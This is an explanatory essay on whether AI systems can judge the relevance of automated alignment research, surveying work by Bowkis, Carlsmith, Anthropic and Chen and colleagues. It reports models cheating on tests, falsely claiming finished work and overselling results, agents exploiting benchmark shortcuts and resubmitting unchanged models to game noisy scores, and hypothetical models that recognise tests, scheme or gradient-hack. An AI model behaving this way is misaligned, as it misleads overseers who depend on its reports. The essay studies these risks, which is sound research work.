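# Can AI systems judge which automated alignment research matters?

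## What relevance is, and what an AI judge of it can be measured against

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and how to detect when they don't. It is part of AI safety research, which *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) defines as research "aimed at understanding, preventing, and mitigating risks from AI systems". Much alignment research is experimental. Researchers might train a small model to misbehave on purpose and check whether their tools detect it, look for traces of dishonesty in a model's internal activations, or build a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. They use measurable stand-ins like these because nobody can safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls these stand-ins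 alignment proxies.

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent (a language model that uses tools and works through many steps) that proposes alignment experiments, runs them and writes up the results with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes one attempt to use such agents, on the problem of supervising a stronger model with a weaker one. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute sketch how the division of labour between people and agents could shift as agents improve. Early on, agents improve results on metrics that people chose, generate test environments and monitor model outputs, while people set the direction and decide what the results imply. Later, agents also invent the metrics and propose the directions, and people have roughly the role of a funding body reading grant reports.

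### Four properties of a result

Suppose an agent invents a training method, applies it to a mid-sized model, and finds that the model's rate of deceptive answers on a deception benchmark falls from 30% to 5%.

A result is correct if it is true as stated. A second team reruns the code and sees the same fall, so this result is correct.

A method or experiment is sound if it can support the conclusion drawn from it. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to research plans and lists improper baselines, data leakage and mismatched metrics as typical flaws. If the agent compared its model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training, and kept the test questions out of the training data, the experiment supports the conclusion that the method lowers scores on this benchmark, but not that it makes models honest. An author can often fix a soundness problem by claiming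 less.

A result or question is novel if it is new to the literature. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had two models search for earlier work and label each proposed experiment as equivalent to existing work, a close variant of it, or distinct from it. A training method, for example, could be labeled distinct.

Relevance is how much a result, if correct, should change what people believe or do about the alignment of the systems they care about. The training method can have the other three properties and almost no relevance, because the next model may be capable enough to recognise the benchmark, give the expected answers there, and behave differently elsewhere. A test can be easy to recognise. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that names its test file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it.

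In an invented example, a safety team applies the method to the new model and starts out 80% confident that the model is not deceptive. A model that is not deceptive gets a low deception score 95% of the time. If a deceptive model cannot recognise the test, it gets a low score only 10% of the time, and by Bayes' rule a low score raises the team's confidence to (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10), or about 97%. If a deceptive model can recognise the test and gets a low score 90% of the time, the same calculation gives about 81%. The measurement is the same and correct in both cases, but the team's resulting confidence depends on whether the new model can recognise the test, which the paper may not report.

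That is part of why relevance is harder to judge from a manuscript than soundness. Reviewers in the UK's national research assessment score originality, significance and rigour, which correspond loosely to novelty, relevance and soundness. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fairly wide group of reviewers can often judge rigour, while judging significance and originality may require close knowledge of the field. It adds that a paper seldom contains grounds for judging its own importance harshly, because authors present their topics as important.

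Relevance is also different from success, because a failed method can still produce a relevant finding. If the agent had found that its improvement vanished once the questions stopped looking like a test, the method would have failed, but everyone relying on that benchmark would have reason to trust it less.

Research taste, a related term, is the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their outcomes are known. Kanke uses it in this sense. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also includes interpreting results, but it measures only the experimental part. It fixes the problem and measures how much computing time a model's chosen experiments need to match an expert's score. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), the task is to pick the next direction, given a goal and the results so far. *IdeaTaste*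 (2026) extends the term to choosing what to read and which methods to try. A model could do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, so a claim that a model "has taste" means little unless the task is specified. Taste also includes judging cost and feasibility, since two people may have no realistic chance of answering an important question in four months.

### Why selection becomes the hard part

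Labour used to limit how much research could be produced. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, cite one system that generated complete papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. They conclude that systems now generate plausible research faster than anyone can show it to be correct or meaningful.

For alignment, judging whether a result is "meaningful" is the worse half of the problem. An agent can rerun code, check a proof by machine, or confirm that a score moved, and these local checks get easier along with the rest of the research. They remove incorrect results and some unsound ones, but not the training method in the example, which passes all of them. If a human expert needs one day to work out what a result implies for the next model, a system that writes a paper every 2.3 hours creates about ten days of expert work per day.

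Somebody or something then has to choose at two stages. Before any experiment runs, a researcher has to decide which proposals deserve computing resources, a step that Ho and colleagues call "scientific triage" and describe as a neglected bottleneck. Afterwards, whoever assesses a model's safety has to decide which finished results to rely on. An agent could pick out a handful of key papers, but Bowkis and colleagues observe that the assessment then depends on trusting the agent's judgment of importance. Accepting an irrelevant result as reassurance can make a dangerous model look safe, while overlooking a relevant one wastes an opportunity.

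### Four yardsticks

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares pieces of research. Testing one requires correct answers, which can come from four sources: expert preferences, the later record, the outcome of the experiment, and the effect on a safety decision.

The most direct way to measure an AI judge of relevance is to compare it with experts. Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers score machine-written proposals from 1 to 5, then tested whether models, shown two proposals, picked the one the researchers preferred. The researchers' instructions included relevance, saying that a good idea should lead to research that makes "Transformative AI go well". But the overall score also covered the quality of the proposed approach, so a judge that could spot unworkable plans but not tell what matters could still agree with the experts some of the time. The experts were also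 rating proposals before there were any results, and they can all be wrong. Trehan and Chopra compare models' choices with the future directions listed in papers. They don't treat the papers' authors as objectively correct, and they report agreement as a description of a model's preferences.

The later record consists of what the research community did next, including which papers reached good venues, which gathered citations, and which problems people took up. *IdeaTaste* compares proposals that models write from the literature as it stood in 2025 with the work that the same communities published in 2026. Such records are large and don't require a panel of experts, but they measure attention. A method that lowers scores on a popular deception benchmark might collect hundreds of citations from later papers that use it as a baseline, and those citations would not show whether the next model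 can recognize the test. A direction that everyone neglected leaves no record, however good it was. Another practical problem is that a model trained after the outcomes were known may have seen them in its training data.

Running the experiment replaces opinion with an observation. Kanke had agents propose small experiments, set a threshold for each result in advance, and state the probability of passing it. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, because a researcher who runs only the favourites never learns what the others would have shown. But a judge may predict an outcome perfectly, such as the fall in score in the running example, and still miss that it is uninformative. Kanke found that some experiments passed the threshold without yielding informative evidence, while others yielded it without passing. Kanke also used three model auditors to rate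 each experiment's research value, which reintroduces opinion. Jaffe and Sherburn also score realised outcomes, but acknowledge that they designed their tasks to be easy to verify with quick feedback, which is rarely possible for the alignment questions that most need a good judge.

A result's effect on a safety decision comes closest to the definition of relevance. Bowkis and colleagues describe an overall safety assessment, a combined estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A developer would decide whether to deploy the model partly based on that estimate. Researchers could record the assessors' estimate before and after they read each new result, then test whether an AI judge can identify which results changed it. No study found so far does this. Ho and colleagues list the sources of correct answers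 for ten research benchmarks, including their own: competition outcomes, performance metrics, human rubrics and labels, and later citations or venues.

The gap is understandable. Deployment decisions are few, and each rests on many pieces of evidence, so one paper's contribution is hard to isolate. Even this yardstick would not measure whether the assessors were right to change their estimate. In the example above, a team that never suspected the new model of recognising the benchmark would go from 80% to 97%, and the result would be recorded as highly relevant.

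### Reading the numbers

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same item as the reference answer. Coin-flipping gets 50% on average, so a score of 55% is only slightly better than chance, and on a small test set it could be luck. The TASTE benchmark of Baig and colleagues has 92 pairs. If the pairs were independent, guessing would score between roughly 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty. The real range is probably wider, because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

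When a judge accepts or rejects items one at a time, its accuracy may not show whether it tends to approve bad items or reject good ones. Researchers therefore also report the false positive rate, the share of bad items that the judge approves. For example, a judge that approves everything finds every good item but has a false positive rate of 100%.

Correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together, from 1 (perfectly) through 0 (no linear or rank relationship, depending on the version) to −1 (exactly opposed). The Spearman version uses only the rank order. If an expert gives four papers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model gives them 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, the correlation is 1, even though the model's scores are nearly the same. Correlation is therefore a suitable measure for a judge that picks the best papers from a pile, but not for one that decides whether any of them is good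 enough. It also doesn't show what the judge is responding to. Langfeldt and colleagues got positive correlations with expert ratings from titles and abstracts alone, and they regard the models' scores as guesses rather than evaluations.

The Brier score grades probability forecasts by averaging the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A judge that gives two experiments an 80% chance each, and sees one pass and one fail, scores (0.2² + 0.8²) / 2 = 0.34. Saying 50% both times would have scored 0.25. It is usually fair to compare a judge with a forecaster who knows only the base rate. If 30% of experiments pass, always answering 30% scores 0.21, and a judge has to beat that to show that its forecasts reflect anything about the particular experiments. Even a good Brier score doesn't prove that a judge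 has taste, since forecasting is easy when the experiments have obvious outcomes.

Every test against expert preference is also limited by how often experts agree with each other. Baig and colleagues estimate that on their benchmark, a second expert shares the first one's preference 77% of the time. Suppose that one proposal in every pair is truly better, and that experts miss it independently and equally often. Two experts who each find it 87% of the time will agree about 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²). A flawless judge would then score only about 87% against one expert's labels, because about 13% of those labels would be wrong. A judge that scores 80% might have better judgment than the experts, or it might have learned the habits of the particular people who labelled the pairs, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

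The assumption of a single right answer is also doubtful. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of their researchers arguing over proposals and traced 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the text. More careful reading won't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. The benchmark reaches 77% partly by keeping only pairs on which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. This makes the labels cleaner but leaves out many of the close calls, where a lab would have most use for a second opinion.

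## Theoretical arguments that relevance in alignment is hard to judge

If experts disagree because each sometimes makes mistakes, a developer can get more reliable judgments by consulting more experts. Three experts who each pick the better of two proposals 87% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will pick it about 95% of the time by majority vote. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that all the experts share. Bowkis and colleagues argue that experts do share mistakes when they judge relevance in alignment, and that AI judges will learn these mistakes from the people who train them.

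### From proxies to flawed judges

Their argument starts from alignment research's reliance on proxies. Capabilities researchers, who try to make models more capable, can usually measure what they want to improve. They train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers cannot measure the property they care about directly, so they have to infer it from a proxy.

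The next premise is that this inference is a fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, do have clear criteria. Fuzziness alone is not much of an obstacle to training AI systems. For example, few people could write down a rule for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but nearly everyone gets the answer right, so their answers make good training data.

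The argument therefore needs the stronger premise that human judgment about what a proxy result implies is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues support this premise with examples from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity forced them to abandon it. Physicists recovered because they could test the idea and try another. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to verify, correct their errors less reliably. In alignment, a developer who trusts an over-optimistic assessment may deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error, and may not get a second attempt.

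This premise has not been established. The aether shows that a whole field can share a mistaken belief, but it doesn't show that alignment researchers share one about deception benchmarks, or in which direction they would be mistaken.

Measuring such a bias would require knowing the right answers. The researchers behind the TASTE benchmark often disagree with each other, which is evidence that some of them are wrong but only weak evidence that they share the same error.

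If human reviewers misjudge relevance, an AI judge trained on their ratings will learn the same mistakes. Developers commonly have people rate a model's outputs and reward the model for the kind they approve of. A judge trained this way learns to predict what people will approve of. Suppose most reviewers think a lower score on a deception benchmark is good news about the next model. The judge will learn to rate such results as relevant, even when the next model can recognise the benchmark. Comparing its ratings with those of the same reviewers will not reveal the mistake.

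### Why errors in machine-written research may be harder to spot

Human researchers misjudge relevance too, so the case against automation needs to compare agents with humans. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that reviewers will miss more in agents' work than in human work.

One argument is that optimisation pressure tends to leave the errors that reviewers are worst at catching. If a batch of draft papers contains 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%, then one round of review and correction leaves 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. The papers now contain half as many errors, but a second round of the same review will catch only 9 of the remaining 50. Training on reviewers' approval also favours errors that reviewers miss, and it continues for much longer than two rounds. Human researchers also write to please reviewers,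 so the difference is one of degree.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may miss these because they look for mistakes they know. The agent that gives its test file a revealing name is easy to catch. Subtler clues are harder to catch. Models can sometimes tell who wrote a text, so a model under test might recognise that an AI wrote the test from details that a human reviewer would never think to check. An error like this changes what the score means without changing the score itself, so the result is still correct but less relevant.

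A larger volume of papers makes both problems worse, because reviewers spend less time on each one. People currently define the metrics, but agents may start to do so too. Anthropic's agents, for example, worked to raise "performance gap recovered", a human-made measure of how much of a strong model's ability survives training by a weaker supervisor. If an agent invents a flawed metric, every later paper that optimises it inherits the flaw. Alignment methods for very capable systems may eventually depend on arguments that people can't follow at all, though this is speculation about systems that don't exist yet.

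Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that existing models write convincing but false proofs, oversell their work and try to game tests. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that, in his experience, models oversell their work, fail to mention problems and stop early, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. These examples show that models often produce work that looks better than it is, but they can't show how much gets past review, because somebody caught all of these errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, so their claim about undetected errors remains a prediction.

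### Ten results that share an assumption

An assessment can also go wrong even when every paper in it is right, because assessors have to combine many results, which may all depend on the same uncertain assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten rely on the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like humans, so if the theory is wrong, the evidence from all of them fails.

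They give no figures, but a made-up case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that each result is positive with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is not. Each positive result then doubles the odds that the model is safe, and ten independent ones multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the odds start even, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to 1 in 1,025, about 0.1%.

Now add a 10% chance that a shared assumption fails, and suppose that each result is then positive with probability 0.8 whether the model is safe or not. A safe model still yields ten positive results with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. For an unsafe model the probability is

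0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0107 = 0.0108.

The chance that the model is unsafe is therefore 0.0108 / (0.0108 + 0.107), or about 9%. An assessor who treated the papers as independent would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than ninety.

More papers of the same sort barely lower the risk. It stays above 9% no matter how many positive results arrive, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the case where the assumption fails. A study that tested the assumption and cut its chance of failure from 10% to 1% would bring the risk down to about 1.1%.

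So the relevance of a paper depends on what evidence the assessors already have. In this example, the first positive result lowers the risk from 50% to about 35%, while an eleventh would lower it by less than 0.05 percentage points. The two papers may be equally good, and a judge that reads each one by itself has no reason to score them differently. To judge their relevance, it has to know what the papers have in common.

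Sometimes it is easy to see that papers depend on each other, as when two of them use the same technique for reading a model's internals. It is harder when they share a less visible factor, such as the training data of the agents that wrote them, a bias common to all the human reviewers, or a concept that the whole field takes for granted. Papers can also depend on each other as a group even when no two of them do. For example, when two coins are tossed, the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. The dependence between papers can also change suddenly. If the next model learns gradient hacking, which means manipulating its own training, every paper that ruled this out fails at the same time.

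Assessors can partly protect themselves against overconfidence. Someone who can't name the shared flaw can still allow a 10% chance that there is one, and will then report an honest 9% risk. In that case automated research would mislead nobody, but it would be much less useful than its volume suggests, since thousands of further papers would not change the figure. Overconfidence returns if the developer wants the risk below 1% before deploying, because somebody then has to argue that the 10% allowance is too cautious, and none of the ten papers can settle that.

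### Letting an agent choose the key papers

Evidence is easier to combine if an agent picks a few key papers out of thousands, because an assessment that rests on fewer results has fewer dependencies to model. But this requires trusting the agent's judgment, which Bowkis and colleagues warn about, and a wrong choice is hard to detect from the chosen papers alone.

An assessor who reads three papers selected by an agent can check whether each is correct and sound, and work out how they depend on one another. To check that the agent chose the right three, she would have to read the papers it left out, which is the work the selection was supposed to save her.

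Suppose the probabilities are the same as before, with no shared assumption, but five of the ten results are positive and five are negative. A negative result is three times as likely if the model is unsafe (0.6 versus 0.2), so given all ten results, the chance that the model is unsafe is 88%. Now suppose the agent blames the negative results on badly written prompts and passes on only three positive ones as the most important. The assessor, who sees only those three, would put the chance at 11%. An agent can cause this error without scheming if it misjudges which results matter.

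Selection may not even remove the correlation, because an agent from the same model family as the agents that wrote the papers may well make the same assumptions and see little point in the one paper that tests them.

### Checking the judge as well as its verdicts

Readers let journal editors choose papers for them and rarely look at what the editors rejected. They rely on what they know about the editors and the review process. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation and contrasts it with output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself. Someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow its claims (output-focused) or ask about the reputation of the professors who wrote it (process-focused). Most checks mix the two. A detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly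 because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it, so the same alibi would deserve less belief if it came from a superintelligence.

The fact that people already evaluate alignment research by reading it is less reassuring when the researcher is an AI. When people read a colleague's paper, they usually also have good evidence that the colleague was trying to do good research and not just to please them. Carlsmith notes that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI, in which case people have to rely more on the output itself.

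Process-focused evaluation also suggests a way to test a judge whose verdicts nobody can check directly. Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can grade only the first two. They train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and treat the result as evidence about how it would do on level 3. A comparable test for relevance would use older results whose importance has since become clear. But the step from those results to open questions might be much larger than the step from level 2 to level 3 in physics, because the open questions concern systems more capable than any researchers have studied.

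The two works also differ in what they require of an AI. Carlsmith wants AIs that safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. If human judgment of relevance is flawed, people working without AI would have the same flaw, so an AI judge that truly matched the best experts would make nothing worse and would be far faster. Bowkis and colleagues can accept this and still object that agents' errors will be harder to find than human ones. The disagreement then depends on this comparison, which they argue for but don't measure.

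The top experts are also hard to identify. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, complaining that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky considered both men honest, but people still couldn't tell who was right.

### How much comfort other sciences offer

AI systems that flatter their evaluators or cheat on tests also cause problems for companies that want to automate drug discovery, product design or AI development itself. Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring, because companies have strong financial reasons to fix such problems and their solutions should help alignment research too.

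He finds this only partly reassuring. A team can restart a training run that failed because of a bad evaluation, but the harm from a flawed safety assessment may be irreversible. The solutions may also come too late, because companies might automate AI development first and biology much later, when little time remains for alignment research or when the available systems are so capable that scheming is a greater danger.

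Alignment research may also be harder to evaluate, depending on the kind of work. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Some work is judged by a number that should go up. What he calls normal science also involves fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was interesting and how to interpret it, but further experiments and mathematics constrain the answers, and people have a fairly good record of judging such work. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, can be checked only by thinking and arguing, and people's record there is much weaker. He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science. It even has an advantage over biology, since researchers can look inside a model and repeat experiments at computer speed.

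Judging relevance is partly empirical and partly conceptual. For the training method that cut a deception score from 30% to 5%, researchers can test whether the improvement holds when the questions don't look like a test. Whether it would carry over to a model that nobody has built yet is also a factual question, but the developer needs the answer before it is available, which makes the question conceptual by Carlsmith's criterion. He accepts that a safety case, an argued case that a system is safe, is at least partly a conceptual project, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence. He adds that the same is true in nuclear power and aerospace, where people still manage to write safety cases.

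Bowkis and colleagues are less confident about the experimental side. An agent that attacks a model to find bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read a transcript and what to report. Each decision affects how much the final number means, even though the task looks well defined from the outside.

One objection is that no experiment can test the case that matters most, a powerful model with a real opportunity to take over. Carlsmith replies that evidence often supports predictions about untested situations. For example, we can be confident that Bob won't stab anybody with a butcher's knife before we ever hand him one. Anyone who doubts such a prediction should explain what makes the new situation different. In alignment there is sometimes a good explanation. A more capable model can recognise tests and subvert them, for instance,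 which Carlsmith regards as a crucial problem. But this doubt is much narrower than the general one about proxies, and researchers can partly investigate it. An AI judge that could identify the differences that threaten a particular result would be useful even if it couldn't estimate how much they mattered.

### Whether skill on verifiable tasks carries over

Some people expect the problem to shrink as models improve. Bowkis and colleagues trace one version of this view to a February 2026 conversation between Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In this version, reinforcement learning (training by reward) on an ever wider range of mostly verifiable tasks will also make models good at tasks that nobody can verify. For example, models already write well, although no program can check whether prose is good.

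In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports steady progress in automating alignment research. During 2025, Anthropic's model Claude began to write almost all of the alignment team's research code and read most of the transcripts. Claude models from Sonnet 3.7 on also passed the team's research brainstorming interview. Leike expects an automated alignment researcher to emerge from many incremental improvements, though he says research taste and other fuzzy tasks might become the bottleneck.

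Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is a fuzzy task that people can supervise. Readers recognise good prose, so training on human feedback or on a model's criticism of its own drafts explains models' writing skill better than transfer from mathematics and code does. The same argument applies to the brainstorming interview. If Claude passes, that shows it can produce ideas the team likes, but not that the team is right about which ideas matter.

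A more careful plan would train a model on a checkable task similar to the real one. Bowkis and colleagues consider a model that learns to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will become good at designing experiments that reveal dishonesty. This might work, because predicting the outcomes well may require learning a lot about what drives a model's behaviour. But if the tests don't measure honesty, the model only learns about flawed tests. Developers also can't confirm that the skill has carried over by grading the new experiments, because the plan is meant for cases where they can't grade such experiments reliably.

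This reply removes some of the evidence for carry-over but doesn't show that carry-over fails. Judging relevance requires some abilities that verifiable tasks also exercise, such as tracing what a conclusion depends on or finding another explanation for a score. An AI that improved at these would probably be a better judge in many cases. The improvement may be more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out, though. If an AI judge objects that ten papers share an assumption, an expert can often check. But the expert learns little from a report of no problems without knowing how often the judge misses one. Developers may therefore have good reason to use the judge's objections long before they have reason to rely on it when it finds no problem.

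Carlsmith thinks general skill may carry over, but perhaps only in much more powerful systems, which would pose a greater risk of scheming. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, is more doubtful about the near future. He thinks the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which research directions matter. In his view, AI can help brainstorm precise versions of a concern but cannot yet replace human judgment about whether a version captures the right concern. In March 2026, he thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months.

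That is a forecast about ability, and a better model could prove it wrong. Bowkis and colleagues' argument would still apply to the better model, because it concerns whether anyone could tell that the model had become a good judge. They suggest looking for evidence in cases with a known answer, such as research completed after a model's training data ends, or questions that only specialists can settle.

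## Case studies of research agents, and who decided that their results mattered

Several teams have let agents take a research project from a first idea to a written result. Their reports show how well the agents did the work. They also show who decided that the question was worth asking and that the answer mattered, though often only in the description of the setup. So far, people have made most of those decisions, usually before the agents started.

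### Papers sent to reviewers

The Japanese company Sakana AI released its AI Scientist in 2024. The system wrote machine-learning papers and scored them with an automated reviewer, so a language model judged work a language model had produced. In 2025, the developers had human reviewers judge papers by the second version. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that three manuscripts went through double-blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. Also in 2025, the company Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People had helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the reply to reviewers. The paper was about jailbreaking, which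 means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, so its subject was close to alignment.

In these two cases, conference reviewers judged that a paper mattered. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this judgment is strong evidence. A reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question may not find out whether a result is correct, new and useful. Papers are also cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and mention only the ones that were accepted. If reviewers accept a worthless paper 10% of the time, a system that writes only worthless papers will still get about two out of twenty accepted.

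### A score that people defined

Anthropic's project on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one used a score instead of reviewers to judge results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose this problem for *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* because people may one day have to supervise models smarter than themselves, and because a program can grade the outcome. They say most alignment research today can't be graded this way. In their version, a model with 0.5 billion parameters labels the training data for one with 4 billion. The main task is to predict which of two chat responses people prefer.

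The score, performance gap recovered (PGR), compares the student with its teacher and with the best it could have done:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy after training on correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. If the student reaches 75% with the teacher's labels, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher.

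Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents proposed methods, ran the experiments and shared their findings, while a remote server kept the correct labels and returned the scores.

The agents never had to ask whether PGR was worth raising. People had judged that a small model teaching a larger one resembles a person teaching a superhuman model, and they then had to judge what a PGR of 0.97 implied. Follow-up tests suggest that the result was less significant than the number alone would imply. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding problems. One worked on both, but the other failed on coding. They also tried a high-scoring method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gained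 half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they didn't get a good enough signal from the larger model. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents were working with.

Some high scores came from shortcuts that raised PGR without using the teacher's labels. On the mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct. On the coding problems, it grouped solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were usually right. Wen and colleagues, rather than the agents, decided that scores obtained this way didn't count, so they kept those two datasets out of the main search.

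The researchers got faster progress and a higher final score when they started each of the nine agents in a different direction, because agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches. But the agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Their predictions about which methods would work were evidently not very reliable, although the researchers don't say how often they were wrong.

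Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role a human played in this work, but people also chose the problem, defined the score, built the datasets and ruled out the shortcuts. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

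### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger search in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They selected ten kinds of misbehaviour that other researchers had studied widely and that a deployed model might plausibly show. The ten include deception, power seeking, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth). For each, they chose three to five benchmarks and an open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve.

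Agents then looked for training methods that would raise the benchmark scores. Four first surveyed the literature. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel and repeated the same cycle. In each cycle, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, ranked a few candidate methods, and wrote a short paper on its top choice before it had any results. A second Claude model checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, a separate program scored it, and the agent posted the result for the others. The search on each failure lasted up to 48 hours and covered between 44 and 221 methods.

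The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. If a model starts at 0.4 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1, a method that raises it to 0.7 closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven gains. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps scores 43%, whereas the ordinary average would be 63%. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero. The best methods scored 96% on reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants), 82% on deception and 67% on jailbreaks, but only 26% on sycophancy.

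Chen and colleagues also tested whether these gains held outside the benchmarks the agents had optimised for. For each failure they hid one benchmark from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains also held when they applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They then ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios, talks to the model under test over several turns, and grades the worst behaviour in the conversation. The trained models did better on almost every failure and conversation length.

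This is good evidence that the agents did more than overfit. It is weaker evidence about relevance, because the same researchers chose the hidden tests using the same understanding of each failure. The hidden benchmark for power seeking was a set of other games from a collection the agents had already optimised on. The one for privacy was a different regulation within the same benchmark. The Petri auditor had instructions to look for the behaviour the benchmarks measure. A method that passes all these tests has changed how a small model behaves in a range of situations where it used to misbehave openly. A developer worried about a model that lies only when it expects to get away with it would still have to decide how much this change matters.

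The rules for choosing benchmarks widen this gap. Chen and colleagues kept a benchmark only if the model's starting score was between 0.05 and 0.9, because agents can't make measurable progress on a test that the model already passes. This filter is sensible for an experiment, but it excludes any failure that a model hides well enough to score above 0.9.

Chen and colleagues argue that their setting is safer to automate than the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, since "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works." The benchmark does show objectively whether the score rose, but the claim that the score reflects deception still depended on people, who read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark before accepting it. If they misjudged a benchmark, the agents had no reason to look for the mistake.

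People also decided in advance how much loss of capability to accept. A method failed the capability check only if the model became clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, and on five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but with 200 test prompts these drops were too small to trigger a rejection. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged. The agents' score doesn't show whether less deception is worth a possible 10-point loss, which someone deciding whether to use one of these methods would want to know.

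### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method for the same benchmarks and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

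The comparison between researchers and agents was uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. The researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winning method look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved their scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. In 26 cases, Chen and colleagues caught an agent trying to exploit this noise by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. They also acknowledge that researchers at the leading companies might have done better than the people they recruited, given more time and stronger incentives.

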